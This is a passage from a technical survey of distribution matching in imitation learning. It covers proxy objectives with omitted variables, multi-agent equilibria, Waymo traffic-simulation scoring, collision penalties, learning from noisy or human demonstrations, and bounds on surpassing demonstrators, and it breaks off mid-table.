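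Their first theorem is that if the system settles in one state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resource to raise one in the proxy. Their example is a service that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises both to 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

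The second theorem gives conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. One is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Only part of this carries over to distribution matching. Many divergences omit variables, as the proxy does, and a robot's time and battery are shared resources. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of a proxy attribute is always better, whereas a divergence has its optimum at the demonstrators' level. Once the learner reaches that level, taking time away from the doors brings no further gain, so the first theorem's argument fails. The argument applies only while the match is out of reach and changing the omitted variable could help close the gap, as with the slow robot.

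*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with proposals to limit how hard a system optimises a flawed objective. Matching already limits optimisation of the matched variables, but an added reward can remove that limit. If the delivery robot also earned a bonus for every second saved, it would always gain from leaving doors open. AMP's speed task is milder because it rewards moving at a particular speed rather than as fast as possible.

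### Equal states, unequal results

State marginal matching leaves actions out of the divergence. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows how much this omission can matter when several agents act together. The demonstrators are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. The paper examines whether learners that match the demonstrators exactly are also in equilibrium.

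If the learners match the demonstrators' occupancy measure over states and actions, and the demonstrators visit every state, then the learners have the same policies as the demonstrators in every state. They therefore inherit the demonstrators' equilibrium.

Matching states alone gives no such guarantee, even if the demonstrators visit every state. The counterexample is a game with three states and two players who always receive the same reward. At every step, each player chooses between two actions, a₁ and a₂. The demonstrators both always choose a₁, spend a third of their time in each state, and earn 2/3 per step on average. In the learned policy, the first player always chooses a₁ and the second always chooses a₂. This pair also spends a third of its time in each state, so the state marginals are identical. But the players move between the states differently and earn −1 at every step,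 the worst possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward falls from 67 to −100. The second player could recover all of the loss by switching to a₁.

A single controller that chose both actions would lose just as much, so this failure doesn't require rivalry. In the chain rule, the divergence on states is zero and the divergence of actions given states is infinite.

Matching actions as well as states is not enough if the demonstrators never visit some states. Suppose two robots often meet at a narrow door, and in every recording one of them gives way. The recordings don't show what a robot should do if the other pushes ahead out of turn. If the learner happens to back off every time, another robot can exploit it by always pushing ahead. Bergerault and colleagues prove that the gain from such a deviation can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), even when the learners match the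 demonstrators' states and actions exactly.

Their positive result for inexact imitation applies when each demonstrator's policy is best whatever the others do. With n agents, none can then gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating, where ε measures how far the learners' action probabilities are from the demonstrators'. For two agents, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 400. No gain in such a game can exceed 200, so the bound is uninformative unless the fit is considerably closer.

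### Remedies and their costs

Matching more variables is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Adding the doors to the robot's three outcomes gives six combinations, which a moderate number of recordings can cover. Adding ten such yes-or-no features gives 3,072. A designer can save data by matching each feature separately, but this ignores how the features are related. If the demonstrators closed only the fire doors, a robot that closed the same number of doors at random would still match. Each added feature also gives a discriminator another possible incidental cue, and the robot another way to inherit the demonstrators' flaws. If they habitually scraped the door frames, it would be better to leave scrapes out of the divergence and penalise them separately.

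*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (Sun and Ma, 2019) deals with recordings in which some actions are missing. Its discriminator compares only states, on the assumption that the reward depends mainly on states. Where the demonstrator's action is available, a second network predicts it from the learner's action in the same state, and the learner receives a bonus when the prediction succeeds. Sun and Ma report scores comparable to those of the best existing methods, even with incomplete actions. However, the bonus does not require the two actions to match, because the network could still predict the demonstrator's action if the learner's always differed from it in the same way.

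Matching transitions, that is, pairs of consecutive states, requires no recorded actions at all. The chain rule gives the part it misses. If learner and demonstrator act in the same environment, then

KL over (s, a) = KL over (s, s′) + average KL over a, given s and s′

where s′ is the next state. The last term counts only actions that differ although they lead from the same state to the same next state. If every action in a state leads somewhere different, it is zero, and matching transitions is as good as matching actions.

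Matching transitions becomes a problem when the learner and demonstrator have different bodies. A slow robot can't reproduce the transitions of a fast one, and Peng and colleagues note that an actor's movements may be physically impossible for their character. Burnwal and colleagues report that methods for such cases usually go back to matching the state marginal, because a slow robot can still visit the same places in the same proportions. The learner then loses the protection that matching transitions provided.

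A third remedy is to penalise side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and its proxy is accurate for those values, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein that avoids listing them by penalising the divergence between the world's states with the system and without it. This amounts to adding a second target distribution, taken from the world without the robot. But delivering a parcel also changes the world, so the designer has to decide which changes to exempt. A penalty on change can also contradict the demonstrations. For example, the demonstrators would close a fire door that someone had propped open, but the penalty would discourage the robot from closing it.

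Designers can also watch the robot and revise the objective when an omitted variable drifts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision improves outcomes, provided that the proxy always covers the attributes people currently care about most, and that the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. For the delivery robot, designers could count open doors every week and add them to the divergence once the count rises. This works only if someone thinks to count doors and the harm from a week of open doors is tolerable.

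## Simulated traffic fitted to human driving

Traffic simulators also match a chosen set of features, which describe how people drive. Developers of self-driving cars test new software in simulation before it goes on the road, and the simulation needs other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Replayed recordings work poorly because a recorded driver can't react. If the car under test brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind runs into it. Simulated drivers that follow a formula for keeping their distance do react, but they give way too readily.

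In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set up a public contest for simulators that avoid both faults. Their employer, the self-driving car company Waymo, supplied the traffic recordings. They call simulated traffic realistic if it matches the full distribution of human behaviour, so the recorded traffic is the target distribution and the simulator is the learner.

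### From 32 futures to one score

In each test scene, the simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement. It then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The contest measures how probable the recorded continuation is under the 32 simulated ones. It can't compare two distributions scene by scene, because the recording contains only one continuation of each scene.

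Thirty-two samples are far too few to estimate the probability of every road user's exact path, so the contest scores separate features in five steps.

1. Compute a feature, such as speed, for each road user throughout the 32 futures.
2. Sort the values into a histogram, with a tenth of a count added to every bin so that no probability is zero.
3. Look up the probability of the bin that contains each recorded value.
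4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities within the scene and take the exponential, which gives a likelihood between 0 and 1.
5. Take a weighted average over the features, then an average over the scenes.

The histogram pools all eight seconds, so a simulated car can brake a second later than the recorded one without losing points. Pooling also prevents even 32 exact copies of the recording from scoring 1.

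Waymo's rules for the 2025 contest, *Sim Agents*, list ten features. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) gives the features' weights.

| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed | 0.05 |
| Motion | Acceleration | 0.05 |
| Motion | Turning speed | 0.05 |
| Motion | Turning acceleration | 0.05 |
| Interaction | Collision (yes or no) | 0.25 |
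| Interaction | Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Time to collision at constant speed (vehicles only) | 0.10 |
| Map | Off the road (yes or no) | 0.25 |
| Map | Distance to road edge | 0.05 |
| Map | Running a red light (vehicles only) | 0.05 |

Collisions and leaving the road together make up half the score. In 2023 they made up 36%, because they counted double among nine features.

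If the contest averaged logarithms throughout, its score would measure the forward KL from the recorded distribution of each feature, up to a constant, and the best simulator would match that distribution exactly. But step 5 averages the likelihoods themselves, which changes the optimum for rare events. Suppose each scene has one road user, and people collide in an unpredictable 1% of scenes. A simulator that also produces collisions in 1% of its futures has an expected collision score of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980, while one that never produces them scores 0.99. Probability matching scores worse than always choosing the better option for the same reason. With several road users per scene, the logarithms in step 4 weaken this bias toward too few collisions but don't reverse it.

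For the other features, varied simulations usually score higher, because a recorded value that falls in a nearly empty bin lowers the likelihood for the whole scene. Montali and colleagues tested a motion prediction model that updated its plan ten times a second. It scored 0.338 when it repeated its most likely future 32 times and 0.421 when it sampled different ones.

### The leading scores

On Waymo's 2023 benchmark, a simulator in which everyone kept their last speed and heading scored 0.287, the contest winner scored 0.645, and 32 copies of the recording scored 0.722. Waymo has since changed the scoring features and weights, so scores from different years aren't comparable. On the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules.

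Pei and colleagues' model, SMART-R1, led the 2025 leaderboard with a score of 0.7858 when they submitted it. The seven other models they list scored between 0.7814 and 0.7852. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7867, but this figure assumes a perfect red-light score for every model, which would also raise SMART-R1 to about 0.7867.

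Both models build on SMART, which represents movement as a sequence of half-second pieces from a fixed vocabulary and predicts the next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. SMART's basic version is trained by behavioural cloning, so its errors compound. A common remedy is closed-loop fine-tuning, in which the model continues from its own simulated positions. At each step it is trained to choose, from its most likely next moves, the one that ends closest to the recording. According to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), models of this kind still dominated the top of the leaderboard in mid-2026.

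### What the recordings contain

The contest's dataset comes from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours. Montali and colleagues say it has few rare events such as close calls and collisions. A simulator fitted to it therefore has few examples of how crashes begin, and the score has few recorded crashes to test it against. They suggest searching real driving for more close calls, or generating difficult starting situations artificially. Either would give a simulator more dangerous situations to learn from, but would also make them too common in the target, so developers who wanted a realistic crash rate would have to correct for the extra cases.

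Common faults pass into the target more easily. The features include speed but not the speed limit, so simulated drivers must speed wherever recorded drivers do to score well. If recorded drivers follow one another closely, a simulator that keeps safer gaps scores lower on distance and time to collision. Even the red-light feature is scored by agreement with the recording, so a simulator scores higher if it runs the light in a scene where the recorded driver did.

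The recordings also cover only selected roads and moments. Montali and colleagues describe the segments as mined, meaning they were chosen from a larger body of driving, so an event may be more or less common in the dataset than on the road. Every scene includes one of Waymo's own vehicles, and people may drive differently around a self-driving car. No simulated road user can enter after the scene begins, so the simulation never includes a child running out from behind a parked van. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the scoring also covers only some road users and favours those that the sensors tracked for long enough.

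### A model of people and a goal for a vehicle

A traffic simulator should reproduce human faults because the software under test will encounter them on the road. Suppose a car is running new software, 2% of the drivers it meets are distracted, and it collides with one in twenty of those and with nobody else. A faithful simulator would produce one collision per 1,000 encounters, but one that left out distracted drivers would produce none, and the software's developers could release it without seeing the problem.

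Several entrants in the 2023 contest nevertheless removed collisions on purpose. One discarded any simulated future in which road users were about to collide and sampled another. Montali and colleagues describe this as trimming the tail of the distribution, and warn that it can also remove collisions caused by the car under test, which would make that car look safer than it is.

Matching human outcomes is a poor goal for the vehicle's own driving policy, because a vehicle that matched them exactly would collide as often as people do. A developer can still use the recordings to learn how people merge or negotiate a junction, but has no reason to copy their distraction or how often they fail. In the contest, entrants must also simulate the self-driving car, and Waymo scores it by the same imitation metrics as the other road users. A high score is therefore no evidence that the car would drive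 more safely than a person.

Even as a model of people, a simulator that matches the recordings can be wrong about new conditions. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how people choose routes, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note that matching observed paths is different from recovering the preferences behind them. A model that reproduces today's routes may fail to predict how drivers respond to a toll or a closed road. Similarly, if new driving software merges more boldly than the recorded cars did, other drivers may react in ways the recordings never show. The contest requires separate models for the self-driving car and for the traffic, so that developers could later swap in new software. But entrants supply both models, so the score doesn't test such a swap. Montali and colleagues suggest evaluating simulators with vehicle policies that the entrants don't control.

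### Adding a collision penalty to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy for the vehicle itself and gave it information about danger that the recordings lacked. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning with SAC. Apart from SAC's usual bonus for random actions, it maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is over the learner's own driving and the second over the recorded driving. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but elsewhere the policy depends mainly on the reward R.

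The reward is the sum of two penalties. The collision penalty is zero when the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away and grows linearly as the gap closes, reaching −1 at contact. The off-road penalty is zero when the policy's vehicle is at least a metre inside the road edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 at a metre or more beyond it. The reward does not cover traffic rules, comfort or progress, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings.

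Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the hard segments, they trained a classifier to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss. All other road users replayed their recorded movements. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments, averaged over three runs. A failure is a segment in which the car collides or leaves the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver's. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that uses a model of how the vehicle moves.

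| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC fails 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. On all segments, MGAIL fails slightly less often, though the gap is about the size of the variation between runs. So the penalty helps most where the recordings offer the least guidance. Some of the improvement could come from BC-SAC covering less distance, but that can't be the whole explanation, since SAC alone covers the least distance and fails more often. SAC alone also swerves and accelerates abruptly. In one scene it slowed down in the middle of a junction and another car hit it from behind, while BC-SAC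 kept a normal speed and passed through safely.

Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. Minor side collisions accounted for 16 of MGAIL's failures and 8 of BC-SAC's. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions because it has no explicit penalty for them and the rest of the manoeuvre looks realistic. Driving off the road fell from 8 cases with MGAIL to 2 with BC-SAC, but encroaching on another lane, which BC-SAC's reward does not cover, rose from 0 to 7.

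In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a replayed vehicle ran into the car after the car had left its recorded path. A real driver might have braked in some of these cases, so replayed traffic probably makes BC-SAC look less safe than it is. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that BC-SAC drives better than its demonstrators. BC-SAC failed in 2.6% of the very hard ten-second segments, and the recorded drivers probably failed in far fewer of them.

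Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the car travel considerably further with little loss of safety, while adding a large one made the results worse.

### Measuring realism and collisions together

Ahmadi and colleagues tested what a similar penalty does to simulated traffic. They fine-tuned SMART by reinforcement learning with several rewards, including the contest's realism score. Because that score applies to a whole set of futures, they rewarded each future by how much the set's score would fall without it, compared with the average future. A future with an unusual but realistic manoeuvre then earns a high reward if the others lack it. The results on the validation scenes, where the standard error of the realism score was about 0.0003, were as follows.

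| Reward for fine-tuning | Realism | Interaction features | Map features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.7804 | 0.8032 | 0.9167 |
| Avoiding collisions and staying on the road | 0.7786 | 0.8037 | 0.9117 |
| The same, plus staying close to the recording | 0.7803 | 0.8039 | 0.9162 |
| Realism score | 0.7830 | 0.8070 | 0.9182 |

Rewarding safety alone made the traffic less realistic. Most of the drop was in the map features, possibly because some recorded road users do leave the drivable area, for instance to enter a driveway.

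For now, though, fewer collisions and more realism can often go together. SMART-R1, which Pei and colleagues also fine-tuned on the realism score, raised SMART's collision likelihood from 0.9693 to 0.9709 and its off-road likelihood from 0.9501 to 0.9554. These numbers measure agreement with the recordings and aren't collision rates. But if no recorded road user had collided, a likelihood of 0.97 would mean roughly 3% of simulated ones collide within eight seconds, far more than in real traffic. Errors in the recorded outlines may account for part of the gap, but most simulated crashes are probably the simulator's own mistakes, and removing them makes the traffic more realistic. A collision penalty, however, would keep pushing the rate down after it reached the human level.

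Simulated traffic can be more realistic but less safe. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART with policies that learn by driving among copies of themselves. Without human data, these policies scored 0.68 for realism, with especially low likelihoods for speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. Adding a small amount of human data to keep them closer to human driving raised the score to 0.725. SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving and fine-tuned in closed loop, scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks.

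The realism score alone can't show this difference, since a model can offset extra collisions with more human-like speeds and distances. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* therefore adds separate rates for collisions, leaving the road and breaking traffic rules, measured over all moving road users. Ahmadi and colleagues also call the score a proxy for realism, and suspect that the leading models get similar results partly because the score can't distinguish between them.

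## Human and noisy demonstrations in place of trained experts

The traffic recordings came from people, but most of the robots in earlier sections learned from other trained programs. These programs are convenient demonstrators because researchers can train an agent on a task's true reward and record as many runs as they need. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, checked whether findings from such demonstrators also hold for human ones. Several findings did not hold on the two tasks where they could compare human and trained demonstrators.

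### Half a million trained agents

Orsini and colleagues wrote a single program that covers most variants of GAIL, with more than 50 design choices as adjustable settings. These included four reinforcement learning algorithms, several reward formulas and seven ways of regularising the discriminator to keep it from fitting its data too closely. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, mostly with randomly drawn settings. Five tasks used simulated walking or running bodies, and the rest used a five-fingered hand that aligns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had one set of recordings from a trained agent and another from a person. For each task, they used 11 recordings and kept only every twentieth state-action pair.

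They judged each choice, such as a reward formula, by the 95th percentile of scores among all agents trained with it. This is roughly the score a designer could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of the other settings. The best choices differed between the two kinds of demonstrator.

| Choice | Trained demonstrators | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | −log(1 − D), as in GAIL |
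| Discriminator's input | States and actions, on most tasks | States only |
| Size of its hidden layer | Matters little | Smaller is better |
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation, which limits the network's slope | PUGAIL, which allows for some of the learner's behaviour already being as good as the demonstrator's |

Human demonstrations also benefited more from regularisation and from a slower-learning discriminator. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's idiosyncrasies than to a trained agent's. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest walking and running tasks, so a researcher who tested only on those would have had little reason to use it.

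Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's formula suits human data because its penalty, unlike the reverse KL behind AIRL's formula, stays finite when the learner can't reproduce what a person did. GAIL's bias towards long episodes can't be the reason, since the learner's episodes in these two tasks always last 200 steps. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule about human data, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge, but they do show that a ranking of methods based on trained demonstrators may not hold for human ones. Such a ranking may also change with the experimental settings. FAIRL did about as well as AIRL in Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, but in Orsini and colleagues' study it did much worse than every other formula, mainly with algorithms that reuse data from earlier policies.

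### What people add to the target

Human demonstrators often stop to think. Suppose the delivery robot's operators always wait ten seconds at a certain junction, and the system records ten state-action pairs per second. Each visit adds 99 pairs with the action "stay" and one with "go". A learner whose policy depends only on the current state can match these proportions by choosing "go" 1% of the time, and it will wait ten seconds on average. But about a tenth of its waits will end within the first second, and another tenth will last more than 23 seconds. Without discounting, its occupancy measure still matches the operators'. An exact match recovers the demonstrator's behaviour only if the demonstrator's actions depend on the current state alone, and Orsini and colleagues point out that a person's may not.

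The pause can do more damage after training, when designers often remove the randomness from a policy. Doing so improved scores in Orsini and colleagues' study, but a robot that always takes its most likely action would never leave the junction.

In the door and hammer recordings, the person could also end the run at any time. Suppose a person takes 120 steps to open the door and spends half of them reaching for the handle. A learner whose run lasts 200 steps must spend 100 of them reaching to match that share, so it has to move more slowly than the person and choose different actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why leaving actions out of the discriminator's input helped. They add that the person may have stopped before the door was fully open, where the task's reward is highest, and that some hammer recordings score so low that the person probably failed. A learner that matched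 all of this would reproduce the incomplete and failed attempts too.

Differences in skill among demonstrators distort the target further because unskilled people tend to be slow. If a practised operator needs 100 steps per delivery and a beginner needs 300, and both record the same number of deliveries, the beginner supplies 75% of the pairs. A discriminator that samples the pairs uniformly will compare the learner mostly with the beginner.

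Corrections are harder to handle because a recording of one includes both the mistake and the remedy. An operator who drifts towards a wall and steers back adds the drift to the target. But if the designer deletes everything near the wall, the learner has no example of how to get away from it. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues criticise methods that keep only state-action pairs resembling an expert's, because such methods discard useful behaviour. They instead select behaviour by the states it leads to. Steering away from the wall would then count as good because it brings the robot back to the middle of the corridor, even if no expert was near the wall.

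### Scores from a labeller

One way to keep flaws out of the target is to have someone score the demonstrations. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, argue that scoring is easier than collecting perfect demonstrations. Even professional basketball games contain about 14 turnovers each, but fans who can't play well themselves can still spot a bad play.

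They assume that a fraction η of the recorded pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones:

p(x) = η p_good(x) + (1 − η) p_rest(x)

A labeller gives each pair x a confidence w(x), the probability that it came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule,

p_good(x) = w(x) p(x) / η

so a designer who multiplies each recorded pair's weight by w(x)/η can run GAIL on the whole pool and match only the good part. Suppose half of the delivery robot's runs come from good operators.

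| Outcome | Whole pool | Confidence | Weighted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Collision | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The weighted target keeps the good operators' own 2% collision rate, because the confidence measures how likely it is that a good operator produced a run, not how good the run was. The target also depends on the labeller's judgement. A labeller who misunderstood the instructions and gave every collision a confidence of zero would remove collisions from the target, while one who was too lenient and gave them 0.3 would raise their share to almost 6%.

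Wu and colleagues developed two methods that need scores for only some of the data. 2IWIL trains a classifier on the scored and unscored pairs, uses it to predict the missing scores, and runs the weighted version of GAIL. IC-GAIL skips the prediction step. It estimates the bad part of the pool by weighting the scored pairs by 1 − w(x), mixes that estimate with the learner's behaviour, and trains the learner until the mixture matches the whole pool, which happens only when the learner matches the good part.

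In the tests, a third of the pairs came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained versions of it, and 20% of the pairs had scores. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the optimal policy, weighted GAIL on the scored pairs alone reached about 0.2 on Walker and at least 0.4 on the other tasks. The two new methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, did much better by also using the unscored pairs, though their gains on Walker were smaller. IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks but learned more slowly than 2IWIL.

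The labeller in these tests was a classifier trained on the demonstration data. Wu and colleagues added random noise to its scores on Ant, found little effect, and concluded that the methods should tolerate human labellers. The noise test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because both objectives are linear in the confidence, and errors that are too high as often as too low cancel out over many pairs. A person is more likely to make errors that don't cancel because they lean in one direction, for instance by mistaking speed for skill.

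Other methods need no labeller. *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* computes the weights from GAIL's discriminator and the learner's current policy. BCND, a form of behavioural cloning, weights each recorded action by the probability that the learner's own policy gives it, which favours common behaviour. Suppose the operators are late in 60% of runs, on time in 30% and collide in 10%. Weighting each outcome by its own frequency raises the late share of the target to 78%. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier methods either need mostly expert data or have to learn a reward function and then run reinforcement learning on it.

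### A few good recordings and a large pool

Demonstrations can also be flawless but too narrow. The problem is worst in offline imitation, where the learner trains only on recordings and never practises. Kim, Seo and colleagues observe in *DemoDICE* that expert recordings cover only a small fraction of possible states and actions, so a learner easily ends up in situations the recordings don't include. Their method combines a small set of expert recordings with a large pool of recordings of unknown quality. The designer has to identify the expert recordings but doesn't have to score the rest.

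With p* for the experts' distribution and q for the pool's, *CEIL* (2023) gives the quantity that DemoDICE maximises as

−KL(ρ‖p*) − α KL(ρ‖q)

The second term keeps the learner close to the pool. A learner that can't practise has no way to find out what happens elsewhere. Rearranging the logarithms turns the expression into

Σₓ ρ(x) log( p*(x) / q(x) ) − (1 + α) KL(ρ‖q)

The first term is now an ordinary expected reward. DemoDICE maximises the whole in three stages, which *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out.

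1. Train a discriminator to separate expert recordings from the pool, and use it to estimate the reward log(p*/q).
2. Train a value network, which accounts for the reward that later steps will bring.
3. Clone the recorded actions, with higher weights for those that the value network favours.

The discriminator never has to keep up with a changing learner, so training is more stable than in GAIL.

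The learner no longer aims for the experts' distribution alone. If every distribution were reachable, the optimum would be proportional to

p*(x)^(1/(1+α)) · q(x)^(α/(1+α))

which is a weighted geometric mean of experts and pool. Take the good operators from the table above as the experts, with collisions in 2% of runs, and a pool with 30% on time, 20% late and 50% collisions. At α = 1, the learner's target contains about 13% collisions, and at α = 0.1 about 3%. The term that protects the learner from unfamiliar situations also lets the pool's flaws back in.

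*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) also argues that staying close to a very poor pool is too conservative. Its method, RelaxDICE, loosens the constraint and achieved an average gain of over 30% across 22 settings with highly suboptimal pools.

A pool of "unknown quality" can still contain excellent demonstrations. The example run on KAIST-AILab's code page, *DemoDICE and LobsDICE*, fills the pool with 100 expert trajectories and 500 random ones. DemoDICE has to find the sixth of the trajectories that came from experts, which is easier than learning from a pool in which every demonstrator is mediocre.

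### Repairing the recordings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, try to correct bad recordings instead of giving them less weight. They train a diffusion model to remove added noise from the state-action pairs in a few recordings known to be optimal. They then add some noise to each flawed pair to blur the flaw, and the model removes the noise and the flaw together. The repaired pairs can be used with behavioral cloning, GAIL or any other imitation method.

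The amount of noise is a compromise. Too little leaves the flaw in place, but the maximum of 1,000 steps erases the original pair. The model then generates new pairs from the few optimal recordings, with the same narrow coverage as those recordings.

Wang and colleagues made flawed recordings by adding noise to an optimal policy's actions or by using saved, half-trained versions of the policy. All methods in the table also received the optimal recordings.

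| Flawed recordings | Their average score | Cloning everything | DemoDICE | Repair, then cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, strong noise | −73 | −22 | −72 | 261 |
| Ant, weak noise | 3,514 | 1,500 | 94 | 2,547 |
| HalfCheetah, strong noise | 567 | 1,262 | 22 | 1,365 |
| HalfCheetah, weak noise | 1,853 | 859 | 768 | 4,042 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained | 3,263 | 1,780 | 4,508 | 4,748 |
| Hopper, weak noise | 3,229 | 3,090 | 3,207 | 1,825 |
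| Hopper, half-trained | 2,597 | 2,712 | 3,306 | 2,265 |

The optimal policies score 4,349 on Ant, 4,624 on HalfCheetah and 3,594 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, a policy cloned from only the few optimal recordings scored −254. Adding the strongly noisy recordings raised the score to 1,262, so even bad recordings can help by widening coverage.

DemoDICE did well with half-trained demonstrators on HalfCheetah and Hopper but poorly with strong noise. When the pool's actions are that noisy, DemoDICE's discriminator can probably separate the optimal recordings from the rest almost perfectly, so the method has little besides the optimal recordings to learn from. Wang and colleagues adapted DemoDICE from another project's code, so its own developers might have got better results.

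Repair followed by cloning scored highest on 20 of 24 data sets when compared with four other ways of using the same data. Wang and colleagues assume that a flawed pair is an optimal pair plus a perturbation. Twelve of the data sets had added noise and so fit this assumption by construction, and the method scored highest on 11 of them. The other 12 came from half-trained policies and needn't fit it, and the method scored highest on 9. But for each data set, they report the result for the amount of noise that gave the highest true reward.

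Repair lowered scores on Hopper with weak noise, where the recordings hardly needed it. Plain cloning scored 3,090, compared with 1,825 after one step of noise and repair and 678 after ten.

A person's flaws may not be perturbations. If an operator takes a different but equally good route, the diffusion model will treat it as a flawed version of the standard route, and the repair will pull the recorded pairs towards the standard one. If operators who pause at the junction are chosen as optimal, the model will learn the pause as part of optimal behaviour and leave it in everyone else's recordings.

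Wang and colleagues ran one test with human data, using ten recordings of operators steering a robot arm to move a nut close to a peg. They treated the two with the highest reward as optimal. The arm succeeded in 86% of 50 trial runs after repair, compared with 76% for plain cloning, 82% for Xu and colleagues' method, which also starts from known good recordings, and 56% for BCND. The lead over plain cloning was five runs out of 50, which could be chance. When they used only the four worst recordings as the flawed set, success rose from 60% with one step of noise to 80% with five, then fell to 48% with thirty.

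## Doing better than the demonstrator: T-REX and D-REX

Weighting or repairing recordings moves the target towards the best behaviour they contain, but not past it. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a ceiling on the learner's performance, even with perfect imitation. In practice no match is perfect, so a learner can perform somewhat better or worse than its demonstrators, within a simple bound.

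### The cap on gains from a close match

The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(ρ, p*) = ½ Σₓ |ρ(x) − p*(x)|

Moving probability from one outcome to another changes the average reward by at most the gap between the best and the worst outcome, times the amount moved. For any reward r on the matched variables, therefore,

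|Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) − Σₓ p*(x) r(x)| ≤ (max r − min r) · TV(ρ, p*)

If the match is exact, the right-hand side is zero and the averages are equal, as in the first section. The delivery robot's outcomes are worth 1 for on time, 0.5 for late and −5 for a collision, a range of 6. A learner at a distance of 0.02 from its demonstrators can average at most 0.12 above or below their 0.25. The learner that never collides (0.7, 0.3, 0) is at a distance of 0.1 and gains 0.6. This is the most the bound allows at that distance, because the learner replaces collisions, the worst outcome, with on-time deliveries, the best.

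By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the learner's and the demonstrators' outcome distributions is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, whichever direction the KL is taken in. A learner with a reverse KL of 0.0005 can therefore gain no more than about 0.095. Matching more closely limits possible gains as much as possible losses. A designer who wants a learner to do much better than its demonstrators needs a different target, or gains in variables that the divergence leaves out.

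### Tilting the target

Tilting changes the target by multiplying each probability by the exponential of a reward:

p_r(x) = p*(x) exp(r(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The table shows what this does to the delivery robot's target with two different rewards. The last column always uses the true values.

| Target | On time | Late | Collision | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
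| Demonstrators | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Tilted by the true values (1, 0.5, −5) | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.0003 | 0.88 |
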